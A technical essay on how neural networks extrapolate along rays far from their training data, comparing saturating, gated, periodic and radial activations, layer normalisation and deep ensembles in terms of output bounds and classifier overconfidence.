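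The proof starts with a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, which receives t(w·v) + b. As t grows, the unit's output tends to 1 if w·v is positive and to −1 if w·v is negative. If w·v is zero, the output stays at tanh(b). (The published proof omits this case, but it doesn't change the result.) The first layer's output therefore tends to a fixed list of numbers. The rest of the network is a continuous function of that list, so the network's output also tends to a fixed value.

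Only the first layer has to saturate for this argument to work. Later layers could use ReLU and the output would still level off, unless a skip connection carried the raw input past the first layer.

The limit depends on the direction only through the signs of the products w·v. With two inputs and 64 first-layer units, 64 lines through the origin cut the plane into at most 128 sectors, and far from the origin the scores are nearly constant within each sector. Close to a sector's edge, the scores level off farther from the origin. A unit with w·v = 0.01 and no bias reaches 0.995 only at a distance of about 300.

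For a classifier, this means that confidence levels off, possibly at a high value. With a gap of 4·tanh(x), confidence is 0.955 at x = 1, 0.979 at x = 2 and 0.982 from x = 3 onwards. The size of the output weights sets the level. If the last hidden layer has 100 units and the two classes' weights differ by 0.5 on each of them, the gap can reach 50, which corresponds to a confidence of 1 − 2 × 10⁻²², so in practice a bounded gap can be as bad as an unbounded one.

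In regression, the plateau can also be far from any training target. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with 64 sigmoid units. No training target exceeded 9, but the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because some units were still far from saturation at the edge of the data and kept raising the output beyond it.

Saturating activations have an advantage when the target also levels off. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares three networks that predict how far the ground settles under a load. Each had two hidden layers of 32 units, was trained on the first two years, and then predicted settlement up to year ten. All three fitted the training data to within 2 or 3 mm. Over the longer period, the typical error was 104 mm with ReLU, which kept adding settlement at a steady rate, and 32 mm with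 tanh and sigmoid, which levelled off too early.

Xu and colleagues found the same dependence on the target when they tested tanh, cosine and quadratic activations. Tanh networks extrapolated well when the target was a sum of tanh functions of the inputs, and badly on other targets. Even then, the training range had to be wide. The tanh curve has reached only 0.76 at x = 1, so data that stop there barely constrain the height of the plateau.

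In their test, each feature ranged from −100 to 100 in training and from −200 to 200 afterwards. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because tanh is within 0.5% of its limit once |x| passes 3. About 97% of each feature's training values therefore already lay on a plateau, and the network only had to continue a constant.

### Smooth relatives of ReLU

GELU and Swish (also called SiLU) are smooth versions of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), and Swish multiplies it by the sigmoid of z. Both factors approach 1 for large positive z and 0 for large negative z, so both functions approach ReLU in either direction. The largest difference from ReLU is about 0.17 for GELU and 0.28 for Swish.

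These small differences cannot build up with distance. If a Swish network and a ReLU network have the same weights and biases, each unit's activation adds at most 0.28 to the gap between them. The recursion of Hertrich and colleagues, with these gaps in place of the biases, shows that the two networks' outputs differ by at most a constant over all inputs.

Their slopes along every ray are therefore equal, and confidence tends to 1 in the Swish network wherever it does in the ReLU network.

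Rocha and colleagues measured this for GELU. A GELU network can grow in both directions even though each unit, like a ReLU, is flat on one side, so they warn against reasoning from a single unit. For example, two GELU units with inputs z and −z add up to z(2Φ(z) − 1), which grows like |z| in both directions. In a 64-unit network that had learned x² between −3 and 3, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's slope was 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while x² is 40,000.

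Fourteen of the 15 trained networks, which had between 4 and 128 units, grew on both sides. The other network ended with only positive input weights, so its left tail went flat. It also had the worst fit among networks of its width.

### Gated units multiply two growing terms

Many language models use layers in which units multiply each other. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that have adopted one such design, SwiGLU. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the input, applies Swish to one of them (the gate) and multiplies the results:

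h(x) = Swish(w·x) · (u·x).

At the point tv, the second factor is t(u·v). If w·v is positive, the gate approaches t(w·v), so

h(tv) ≈ t²(w·v)(u·v).

If w·v is negative, the gate shrinks exponentially, so the product goes to zero. With random symmetric weights, half of the units therefore vanish far away, a quarter rise in proportion to t², and a quarter fall at the same rate.

A second gated layer multiplies sums that already grow like t², so its output can grow like t⁴. With L layers and nothing between them to limit the values, the exponent can reach 2^L, as it does for the squared ReLU kernel of Ziomek and colleagues. Skip connections don't prevent this, because they only add terms that grow more slowly.

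The outputs of networks that multiply features typically grow this way. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of such networks, includes a theorem that a polynomial network extrapolates along a ray as a polynomial of no higher degree than the network.

Confidence then approaches 1 sooner than in a ReLU network. If the logit gap grows like t², an input has to move only 10 times as far out to offset a temperature of 100, while in a ReLU network it would have to move 100 times as far.

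Quadratic growth is correct if the target is quadratic. A network with one hidden layer and the activation z² computes a sum of squares of linear functions, which is the form of the quadratic targets that Xu and colleagues used. These networks extrapolated well from features between −1 and 1 to features between −5 and 5, but those with three hidden layers did not. Squaring three times produces a polynomial of degree 8, and to match x² everywhere, training must cancel all the higher terms exactly. At x = 5, a leftover term of 0.001·x⁸ adds 391 to a target of 25.

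For language models, the growth matters mainly as an engineering problem. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *PowLU* that SwiGLU amplifies large values into outliers, which can exceed the range of the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats used to speed up training. In their runs, the loss began to jump after about 76,200 steps with SwiGLU in 8-bit precision, while a 16-bit run stayed stable. One existing remedy caps both factors in SwiGLU's product, so each unit tends to a constant along a ray, like a saturating activation.

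Their own replacement, PowLU, is for positive x

x^(1 + 3/(√x + 1)) / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

PowLU's exponent falls slowly towards 1, so the function ends up growing almost linearly. At x = 100 it is about 351, compared with 10,000 for SwiGLU with equal inputs. PowLU performed about as well as SwiGLU in models of up to 124 billion parameters. Because it still grows, though more slowly, its tail still pushes a classifier towards certainty.

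In a standard transformer, however, the inputs to a gated layer do not grow with distance. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) points out that both weighted sums in a SwiGLU block take inputs that have just passed through RMS normalisation, which divides them by their root mean square. The quadratic law describes the gated layer by itself, and the next section explains how normalisation changes that behaviour.

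### Why sine networks are hard to train

A sine unit oscillates forever instead of levelling off or growing. If the logit gap is 4·sin(x), confidence swings between 0.5 and 0.982 and exceeds 0.9 along 63% of the ray. A single sine network therefore doesn't become reliably uncertain far away, but averaging over many networks with different frequencies does produce reliable uncertainty there, as a later section explains.

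Sine units can continue a repeating pattern beyond the training data, which ReLU units cannot. *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks* (Robin, Scaman and Lelarge, 2022) shows that this continuation is well defined, because only one continuous function with a period at most half the length of the training window can fit the whole window.

The difficulty is finding that function by gradient descent. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to sine not being monotonic. Adding 2π to a unit's input doesn't change its output, which creates infinitely many local minima, and a gradient contains only local information about a global pattern.

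We can see how narrow the target is by fitting sin(ωx) to sin(x) on a window of length R centred on zero. Apart from small terms, the mean squared error is

1 − sin(u)/u,  where u = (ω − 1)R/2.

The loss is lowest at ω = 1, but the valley around that point extends only about 9/R to either side. Outside the valley, the loss ripples and has other local minima. A longer record makes the frequency harder to find, because ω has to start within about 0.29 of the correct value for a window of five periods and within 0.029 for fifty.

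Xu and colleagues had this problem when they trained cosine networks on cosine targets. They limited the tests to one or two inputs because larger problems were too hard to optimise, and reported only the networks that reached a low enough training error. Their good results therefore don't show how often training fails. *Empowering Convolutional Neural Nets with MetaSin Activation* mentions the same problems in image models, where sine networks need careful initialisation and have degenerate local minima.

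A low training error does not guarantee good extrapolation. Robin and colleagues found that ordinary sine networks with one hidden layer fitted the training window but failed outside it. Many units kept small amplitudes at frequencies unrelated to the signal. These contributions nearly cancelled inside the window but fell out of step beyond it, which made the prediction fluctuate.

They initialized the frequencies π/R apart, which puts at least one unit well inside the valley for every frequency in the covered range. They also added a penalty that favours a few large amplitudes over many small ones, and faded it out during training. On a simple cosine, the resulting network stayed accurate beyond 100 periods, with errors several orders of magnitude below those of the alternatives.

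Even so, the prediction eventually drifts out of phase unless the learned frequency is exact. If the true frequency is 2 and the network has learned 2.001, the prediction is 0.31 radians out of phase after 100 periods and has the wrong sign after 1,000. For this reason, the errors of Robin and colleagues' network grew with distance on a signal with 25 harmonics. The method was also slow, taking 13 to 20 minutes to estimate one frequency, while a classical periodogram (a scan over candidate frequencies) took under a second.

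### Snake: a straight line with a ripple

Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation that is periodic in part but never decreases:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a.

Snake's slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative. The constant a sets the frequency of the ripple. "Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It" recommends values of a from 0.2 to about 0.56 for ordinary tasks such as image classification, where Snake matched ReLU, and from 5 to 50 for periodic data.

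They also proved what they call a universal extrapolation theorem. For any periodic function that is smooth apart from finitely many kinks or jumps per period, there is a sequence of one-hidden-layer Snake networks that converges to it at every point of the real line as the width grows. The convergence is uniform if the function is continuous. Ordinary approximation theorems only cover a bounded interval.

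The proof builds a Fourier series. Any such function is a sum of sines and cosines, and two Snake units make a cosine, because

Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = (1 − cos(2ax))/a.

The linear terms x and −x cancel, and the periodic terms add up. Shifting the inputs turns cosines into sines, so four units are enough for each harmonic.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The construction is also sensitive to small errors in the weights. If the two input weights are 1 and −0.99 instead of 1 and −1, a linear term with slope 0.01 remains and shifts the prediction by 10 at x = 1,000.

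In experiments, a Snake network with a = 10 learned a sine wave and continued it at the right frequency, though with a slightly wrong amplitude. Another learned the weekly temperature on Minamitorishima, a Japanese island, and continued the yearly cycle, while tanh and ReLU networks failed to fit even the training data. A third learned from 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days. Its forecasts stayed between 35.5 and 37.5 °C and had their daily minimum at around 4 a.m., although none of the readings were taken between midnight and 8 a.m. Tanh and ReLU networks predicted temperatures above 39 °C within 20 days.

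The body temperature forecast had no test set, so it could be judged only on plausibility, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the same paper, Snake had the lowest error of all the methods in predicting a US stock index from February to May 2020. The authors then extended the forecast and warned of a recession lasting until about early 2022, but US share prices reached record highs later in 2020.

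Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, repeated the set-up and got much worse results. Training often raised the frequency of the Snake units until their ripple was negligible, and the units then served as almost straight pieces joining the training points. In the simplest test, a single Snake unit was trained on data from another Snake unit with *a* = 1, starting from a value of *a* between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a minority of runs reached *a* = 1, and the rest settled in nearby local minima.

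They also compared activations and architectures on periodic signals scaled to the range −1 to 1. The networks trained on ten periods and had to predict five more on each side.

| Model | Mean squared error outside the training range |
|---|---|
| Sine | 0.209 |
| Snake, fixed a | 0.375 |
| Snake, trainable a | 0.391 |
| x + sin(x) | 5.095 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 |
| Best population method | 0.046 |

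A flat line at zero has a mean squared error of 0.5 on a full-height sine wave and 0.33 on a sawtooth, so Snake did little better than predicting zero everywhere. The error of 5.095 for the x + sin(x) activation must come from predictions outside the signal's range, because two numbers between −1 and 1 never have a squared difference above 4. A linear trend remaining in the network's output would explain this error, but the same activation scored 0.399 on noisy signals, so a few runs with very large errors may dominate the average.

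The winning methods had the advantage of training a population of small networks, each with its own guess at the period, and searching for periods between 0.5 and 1, the range from which the true periods came. But this doesn't fully explain Snake's poor results, because Snake also lost to plain sine units.

The role of a helps reconcile the two sets of results. Snake with constant a is the a = 1 version with its input multiplied by a and its output divided by a. Neighbouring weights can absorb both factors, so a is not really an extra parameter. In practice, it determines which frequencies are present when training starts. A well-chosen value starts some units in the right valley of the loss, but with a poor one, training faces the same search problem as with sine units.

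More recent work tends to keep the periodic part separate. *FAN* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Snake has a limited effect outside the training range. It replaces part of each layer with sine and cosine units and keeps an ordinary activation for the rest. The resulting networks continued several periodic functions that standard networks, including transformers, could not. In a transformer for time series, the change reduced the average squared error from 0.994 to 0.839. ReLU-type ordinary units, however, keep their linear tails.

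*Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) keeps the activation unchanged and encodes each input as a list of binary digits. With a fixed number of digits, every encoded input is a corner of the same cube, so the network never receives an input far from the training data.

For a classifier, Snake's ripple makes no difference to the final confidence. The term sin²(ax)/a always lies between 0 and 1/a, so each layer passes on its input plus something bounded. Following this through a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L gives

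f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x + a bounded term.

Far away, a Snake network is therefore a linear classifier plus a bounded oscillation. If the rows of the product matrix all differ, one logit grows faster than the others in almost every direction and confidence tends to 1, as with ReLU. The slopes are more constrained than in a ReLU network, because reversing the direction flips the sign of every slope. With two classes, the inputs tv and −tv therefore get opposite labels when t is large enough, each with confidence near 1.

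### Radial basis functions do become uncertain

The networks that lose confidence far away, as Hein and colleagues prove, use units that respond to distance. A radial basis function network stores its N training inputs x₁ to x_N and gives class k the logit

fₖ(x) = Σ αₖₗ·e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

with one term for each stored input. The constant γ sets how quickly a stored input's influence fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored input. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients, and let α be the largest such sum. The theorem states that if

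r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

then each of the K classes has a probability within ε of 1/K.

This holds because every exponential in the sum is at most e^(−γr²), so no two logits differ by more than α·e^(−γr²). The condition on r makes this difference at most log(1 + Kε). The probability of class k is 1 divided by a sum of K terms of the form e^(fⱼ − fₖ), and each term now lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε, and at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)), which is more than 1/K − ε.

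With γ = 1, α = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.16. Beyond it, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 in every direction. Making the coefficients a hundred times larger raises the distance only to 3.04, because the distance grows with α as the square root of a logarithm. Large weights therefore cannot prevent the decay, whereas in a tanh network they determine the constant confidence far from the data.

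The choice of γ matters much more. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves a 784-pixel image a distance of about 2.8. With γ = 1, a training image with this slight noise added would count as far away unless another stored image were closer. Lowering γ to 0.01 avoids this, but an image must then be ten times as distant to count as far away.

The sum α also grows with the number of stored inputs. If 60,000 inputs each contribute 0.1, α is 6,000 and the required distance at γ = 0.01 is about 33. No two images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 are more than 28 apart, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about valid images. Confidence could still be low on many of them, since the bound assumes all stored inputs are equally close and push in the same direction.

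The limit is uniform only because the logits have no bias terms. If one of two classes had a bias of 4, confidence far from the data would tend to 0.982, the same limit as in the tanh example.

Hein and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem. Using a decaying activation in an ordinary layer doesn't provide one, because each unit depends on the input x only through a weighted sum w·x. Its output fades as x moves along w but stays constant as x moves at right angles to w.

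*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests a local gate proportional to tanh(g)/cosh(g), where g is w·x plus an optional bias. The gate approaches zero as g becomes large in either direction. Far from the origin, along almost every direction v, the gate decays exponentially, so the gated product also fades to zero. If w·v is exactly zero, a gate with a nonzero bias stays at a nonzero constant while the other factor keeps growing in proportion to distance.

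## How layer normalisation bounds the output

Tanh bounds a network by levelling off each unit separately. Layer normalisation bounds a whole layer at once, by dividing the layer's values by their spread. For a layer with d values z₁ to z_d, it computes

LN(z)ᵢ = (zᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean of the values and σ is their standard deviation. Most implementations then multiply each result by one learned constant and add another, which changes the size of the bound but doesn't remove it.

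Multiplying all the values by a positive number multiplies μ and σ by the same number, so the normalised values don't change. Suppose the normalisation comes right after the first linear layer. At the point tv, that layer produces t(Wv + b/t). The factor t cancels, so the normalised values are LN(Wv + b/t), which tends to LN(Wv) as t grows. The rest of the network is a continuous function of these values, so its output tends to a constant that depends on the direction v. If all entries of Wv are equal, subtracting the mean removes the tWv term, and the normalised values are LN(b) at every distance.

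The normalised values are also bounded before they reach this limit. They add up to zero and their squares add up to d. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that no value can therefore exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is about 11.3 for a layer of 128 units. The small constant that implementations add to σ² to avoid dividing by zero only makes the values smaller.

### One network with and without normalisation

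The worked example from the section on rays, 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x), feeds the values x, x − 1 and −x into its three ReLUs. Normalising these values first turns them into

(2x + 1, 2x − 2, 1 − 4x) / √(8x² − 4x + 2).

The top and bottom both grow in proportion to x, so each value levels off.

| x | Output without normalisation | Output with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 100 | 1.414 |
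| −10 | 10 | 1.413 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.449 |
| 10 | −7 | −0.435 |
| 100 | −97 | −0.681 |
| 1,000 | −997 | −0.704 |

The limits are √2 on the left and −0.707 on the right, and the output never exceeds 2.83 in size.

Layer normalisation has the same effect later in the network. Along a ray, the earlier ReLU layers eventually give it values of the form pt + q, with one p and one q per unit. Dividing by the spread removes the growth in t, so the normalised values tend to LN(p), or to LN(q) if all the p values are equal.

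### Paths around the normalisation

This argument holds only if every path from input to output passes through the normalisation. If a skip connection added x to the output of the normalised example, the result would be 999.3 at x = 1,000 and would keep growing as x increased.

Most current transformers have such skip connections. A typical block takes a list of values z, called the residual stream, and returns z + F(LN(z)), where F is an attention or feedforward layer. F receives only normalised values, so it adds a bounded amount, while z itself passes through unchanged. The amount is bounded even for the gated SwiGLU layers of the previous section, whose output would grow like t² on unnormalised inputs. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that after many blocks, the stream equals the embedded input plus a bounded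 amount. If the output layer receives this stream directly, its scores follow a straight line plus a bounded term, so a classifier's confidence usually tends to 1, as it does with Snake.

A standard transformer's output is bounded because the model applies one more normalisation after the last block. Naim and colleagues prove that with this final normalisation and any continuous output layer, the prediction stays within a fixed range for all inputs. Such a model therefore cannot match any non-constant polynomial over the whole number line.

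Researchers trained 12-layer transformers to predict the value of a polynomial at a new input x, given examples of its values at other inputs. As x grew beyond the training range, the models' predictions levelled off at fixed limits that did not depend on the polynomial or the examples.

The output converges for large positive x because the model embeds x as x·e plus a constant, where e is a learned vector, and the blocks add only a bounded amount. As x grows, the final normalisation gives nearly the same result as normalising e alone. The examples affect only the bounded part, whose share of the total approaches zero. Naim and colleagues explain the convergence partly by how attention behaves for large x, but this argument works for any blocks whose contribution is bounded.

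Removing the final normalisation did not make the predictions correct. In one test, the inputs stayed between −1 and 1, but the coefficients of a straight line came from a range σ times as wide as in training. Least squares is still exact here. The table gives the transformers' mean squared errors and the expected error of always predicting zero, 4σ²/9.

| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
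|---|---|---|---|---|
| With final normalisation | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Trained without it | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

The two transformers failed in almost the same way, so the bound is not the main cause of the error. Another model, trained on inputs from 0 to 1, also failed on inputs from −1 to 0, where no input was larger in magnitude than those in training.

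### Tanh in place of normalisation

Some recent transformers have no normalisation layers but keep a bounded output. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each of these layers, including the final one, with Dynamic Tanh,

γ·tanh(αx) + β,

applied to each value separately, with learned constants α, β and γ. Far along a ray, each value in the final layer tends to β + γ or β − γ. The limit therefore depends only on the signs of the growing values, whereas layer normalisation also preserves their relative sizes.

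Ziomek and colleagues speculate that Dynamic Tanh works well because it enforces the levelling-off that layer normalisation produces in very wide networks. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives an alternative based on an inverse square root, which handles unusually large values more like layer normalisation does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched many functions and selected Derf, which applies the error function, another S-shaped curve, to αx + s. Derf outperformed both layer normalisation and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. These benchmarks don't test inputs far from the training data, but Derf also levels off and bounds the output in the same way as Dynamic Tanh.

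### What training adds

The architecture guarantees that a fixed network's output is bounded, but the size of the bound depends on the weights. Doubling the output weights doubles the bound. Ziomek and colleagues instead derive a bound that depends on the training data, working in the NTK regime, where training is equivalent to kernel regression.

Their Theorem 3.2 covers fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations and at least one layer normalisation, placed anywhere. Each such network has a constant C such that K(x, x) ≤ C for all inputs x. Without normalisation, K(x, x) grows without limit.

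With one hidden layer, the change to the kernel is easy to see. The earlier kernel was |x̂||x̂′|·κ(u), where x̂ is the input with a 1 appended and u is the cosine of the angle between x̂ and x̂′. Normalising before the ReLU removes the two lengths and leaves

K(x, x′) = κ(u).

In a very wide layer, the spread σ of the values is proportional to |x̂|, so dividing by σ removes the length of x̂ from the forward computation. The derivatives with respect to the first-layer weights also contain a factor of x̂, which grows with distance, but the derivative of the normalisation contains 1/σ, which cancels that growth. K therefore depends only on the angle between its two inputs, and since κ(1) = 2, K(x, x) equals 2 for every input.

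Ziomek and colleagues prove the same for deeper networks that normalise right after the first linear layer. Their proof simplifies the derivative of the normalisation incorrectly, keeping only the direction that the normalisation removes. The conclusion still holds because the correct derivative is also 1/σ times a matrix that depends only on normalised values. If the normalisation comes later, the growth from the earlier layers appears in both the numerator and denominator of a fraction, which tends to a constant.

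In the earlier example with one training point, x = 1 with the label 1, the normalised network predicts κ(u)/2. This is 0.706 at x = 10 and 0.649 at x = 100, and it tends to 0.643 as x → ∞ and to −0.064 as x → −∞. Without normalisation, the predictions at x = 10 and x = 100 were 5.0 and 45.9.

One extension of the theorem covers GELU and Swish. Another covers convolutions and attention, provided the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. Neither applies if a skip connection bypasses the only normalisation layer.

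### The size of the bound

Theorem 3.3 turns the bounded kernel into a bounded prediction for any training set. We can derive it from the minimum-norm solution f(x) = β·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features behind the kernel. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and the length of φ(x) is √K(x, x), so

|f(x)| ≤ |β|·√K(x, x) ≤ |β|·√C.

The length |β| is the kernel norm of f, the quantity that training minimises among all exact fits. It depends only on the training data. If M is the table of kernel values between the n training inputs and y is the list of labels, then |β|² = yᵀM⁻¹y. This is at most nY²/λ, where Y is the size of the largest label and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M. The eigenvalue is small when the kernel barely distinguishes some of the inputs. The result is

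|f(x)| ≤ Y·√(Cn/λ).

Ziomek and colleagues print a different constant, n·√(CY/λ). This formula cannot be right in general, because doubling all the labels doubles every prediction but raises the bound by a factor of only 1.41. For example, with a single training point labelled 100, C and λ are both 2 and the printed bound is 10, but the trained network outputs 100 at that point. One cause is that the proof bounds the length of the label vector by √(nY) instead of √n·Y. The printed constant is a valid upper bound whenever the largest label is no bigger than the number of examples, which is usually true in practice.

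The bound can be much larger than the labels. For the training points 1 and 1.1 with labels 1 and −1, λ is 0.0174 and the bound is 15.2. The prediction stays between about −3.5 and 3.6. It levels off near −3.5 far to the right, whereas the network without normalisation keeps falling by 2.4 per unit.

The theorem bounds the average prediction over random initial weights. A stronger version in the paper's appendix bounds the average absolute prediction by the same constant, but this cannot hold as printed. If every label is zero, the constant is zero, yet individual trained networks still give nonzero predictions between the training points because each keeps part of its random initial function.

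### Fitting the data is not enough

A low training loss alone does not guarantee a small output, even with layer normalisation. Ziomek and colleagues state in Proposition 3.4 that, for some architectures with normalisation, no single bound holds for the outputs of all networks that reach the lowest possible training loss.

Their construction has no skip connection. It makes the normalisation almost ineffective by adding two very large constants of opposite sign to the layer. For one value x, the layer contains 1/ε, x, −x and −1/ε, where ε is tiny. The constants dominate the spread, so the normalisation divides by nearly the same number for every ordinary input, and the next layer multiplies the result back up. After recombining x and −x, the network computes

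x/√(1 + ε²x²).

With ε = 0.001, the output is 9.9995 at x = 10 and 707 at x = 1,000, and it approaches a limit of 1,000 as x grows. Every network in the construction is therefore still bounded. The proposition holds because ε can be as small as we like, but a small ε requires weights and biases of order 1/ε. There is no evident reason for gradient descent to reach such values from ordinary initial weights, and in the NTK regime the weights barely move.

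The construction fits the data only approximately for any ε above zero. A simpler argument avoids this approximation. Normalised inputs lie on a sphere, so a flat boundary can always separate a new input from any finite number of training inputs. A ReLU in a later layer can therefore be off for the whole training set and on for the new input. Raising that unit's output weight makes the output at the new input as large as we like without changing the training loss. Theorem 3.3 rules this out in the NTK regime because the minimum-norm solution gives such a unit no weight unless fitting the data requires it.

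### Toy curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues added layer normalisation to the small ReLU networks they had trained on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. The outputs then quickly levelled off outside the training range instead of continuing in a straight line. It made little difference whether the normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the last or both.

The first practical test used networks of the same size and 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The networks predicted a measure of how far atoms lie from their positions in a reference structure. They trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. The test set of larger proteins had only about 1,100 examples, judging by the size of the training set. R² measures how well the predictions match the true values.

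| Model | R² on familiar sizes | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before both hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins. Errors grew with surface area in every network, but fastest in those without normalisation. This fits the theory. The gap of 0.19 is large compared with the 95% confidence intervals of about 0.02 over ten random seeds.

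XGBoost's predictions are also bounded at every distance, because it adds up decision trees that each have finitely many possible outputs, but it had the lowest score on larger proteins. A bounded output is therefore not enough to explain the advantage of the normalised networks, which may also come partly from how normalisation changes the function learned near the edge of the data.

The second test was to estimate people's ages from photographs in UTKFace, a data set of over 20,000 images with ages from 0 to 116. The networks were trained on people labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and tested on the remaining category, "Others". A fixed, pretrained image network supplied the features for two trainable layers of 128 units. Over 250 seeds, the average R² on the new group was 0.47 with normalisation before the first trainable layer and 0.42 with normalisation before both. Normalisation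 before only the second layer gave a lower score, but still clearly a better one than no normalisation. All the versions performed about equally on the groups used in training.

This experiment is a weaker test of behaviour far from the training data. Faces from a new group have ordinary pixel values and need not produce unusually large features, so growth along a ray may have little effect on the results. The learning rates also differed, with two of the normalised versions using 0.003 and the unnormalised network using 0.001, though the best version, which applies normalisation before the first layer, also used 0.001.

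### Bounded outputs can still be wrong or overconfident

If the target continues in a straight line outside the training data, layer normalisation prevents the network from extrapolating correctly. In the toy experiment on a line, the standard ReLU network correctly continued the trend, while the normalised networks levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present layer normalisation as a solution to extrapolation. Layer normalisation makes sense if large errors are harmful and the trend outside the data is unknown, for example when a network sets the voltages of a robot arm.

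An output that levels off can also hide a failure. Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant output is in some respects more dangerous than one that visibly diverges, because it raises less suspicion. A simple range check can catch a protein prediction of 10,000, but not one that settles near the average of the training data.

As with tanh, the bound keeps a classifier's confidence below 1 but doesn't make it low. If the output layer directly follows the final normalisation, and w is the difference between the output weights of two classes, then the logit gap is at most |w|·√d, ignoring the learned constants. With |w| = 1 and d = 128, the cap is 11.3, which allows a confidence of 0.99999. With d = 4,096, a common width in language models, the cap is 64, and the confidence can be within 10⁻²⁸ of 1. These are worst cases, and a normalised vector in a random direction typically produces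 a gap of about 1, or a confidence of 0.73. The network's confidence about a distant input therefore depends on whether the limiting vector for that direction resembles those of a class it has learned.

If the layers before the normalisation have no biases, scaling the input has no effect on the output. A training image whose pixel values are multiplied by a million gets the same confidence as the original. This is reasonable if brightness is irrelevant to the task, but it also means the network cannot become less certain as scaling moves the image away from the data.

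Capping the logit gap makes temperature scaling more useful. In an ordinary ReLU network, the gap keeps growing with distance, so confidence eventually approaches 1 at any fixed temperature. With two classes and a gap of at most 11.3, a temperature of 5 keeps confidence below 0.91 at every distance. But the same limit applies to familiar inputs, so temperature alone does not separate them from unfamiliar ones.

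Normalisation can also help a model lower its confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes "confidence neurons" in the language model GPT-2, which add large values to the residual stream in directions that hardly affect the relative scores of possible next words. The final normalisation then divides by a larger spread, which shrinks all the score gaps and makes the probabilities more even. Versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation lose this mechanism. GPT-2's inputs come from a fixed table of embeddings, so they cannot move ever farther out along a ray. In a model with unbounded numerical inputs, the same neurons would lose their influence with distance, because their inputs are normalised and so they can add only a bounded amount to a residual stream that keeps growing.

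## Whether averaging over many networks restores doubt

Another way to reduce overconfidence is to keep the ReLU network but average the predictions of many versions of it. If the versions make different predictions for an unfamiliar input, averaging lowers the confidence. Far along a ray, however, the average's confidence usually levels off at a value between complete doubt and near-certainty, which depends on how much the versions' slopes differ.

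### Ensembles turn into votes

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the examples. As *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. An ensemble typically has five members.

Far out along almost every ray, each network in a ReLU ensemble assigns nearly all its probability to one class. The ensemble's average probability for a class therefore approaches the fraction of networks that predict it. If three of five networks predict one class and two predict another, the ensemble's confidence approaches 0.6. If all five predict the same class, it approaches 1, as it would for a single network.

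The average therefore stays uncertain only in directions where the members disagree, and these can be rare. Suppose five classifiers with two inputs have straight decision boundaries through the origin, at angles of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. They disagree only in two wedges of 4 degrees each, which make up 2.2% of all directions. The wedges get wider with distance, but their share of directions stays the same.

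The members of a small ensemble can also agree by chance. In the earlier NTK example with one training point, about three quarters of trained networks slope upwards far to the right. If we treat their output as a logit, the confidence of a very large ensemble tends to about 0.75. But in about a quarter of five-network ensembles, all five networks slope the same way, and the confidence tends to 1.

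Regression has no softmax, so the disagreement can grow with distance. In the same example, the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.66, so at x = 100 the predictions have a standard deviation of about 66. With saturating activations, the spread levels off. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested models that predict the energy of groups of atoms and found that their estimated uncertainty sometimes stopped growing, or fell, under extreme extrapolation. The paper suggests that saturated tanh units may be the cause.

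*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared five methods on inputs outside the training range. An exact Gaussian process, a classical method that treats the unknown function as random, estimated its uncertainty best. The deep ensemble came second, but it was overconfident at the edge of the training data.
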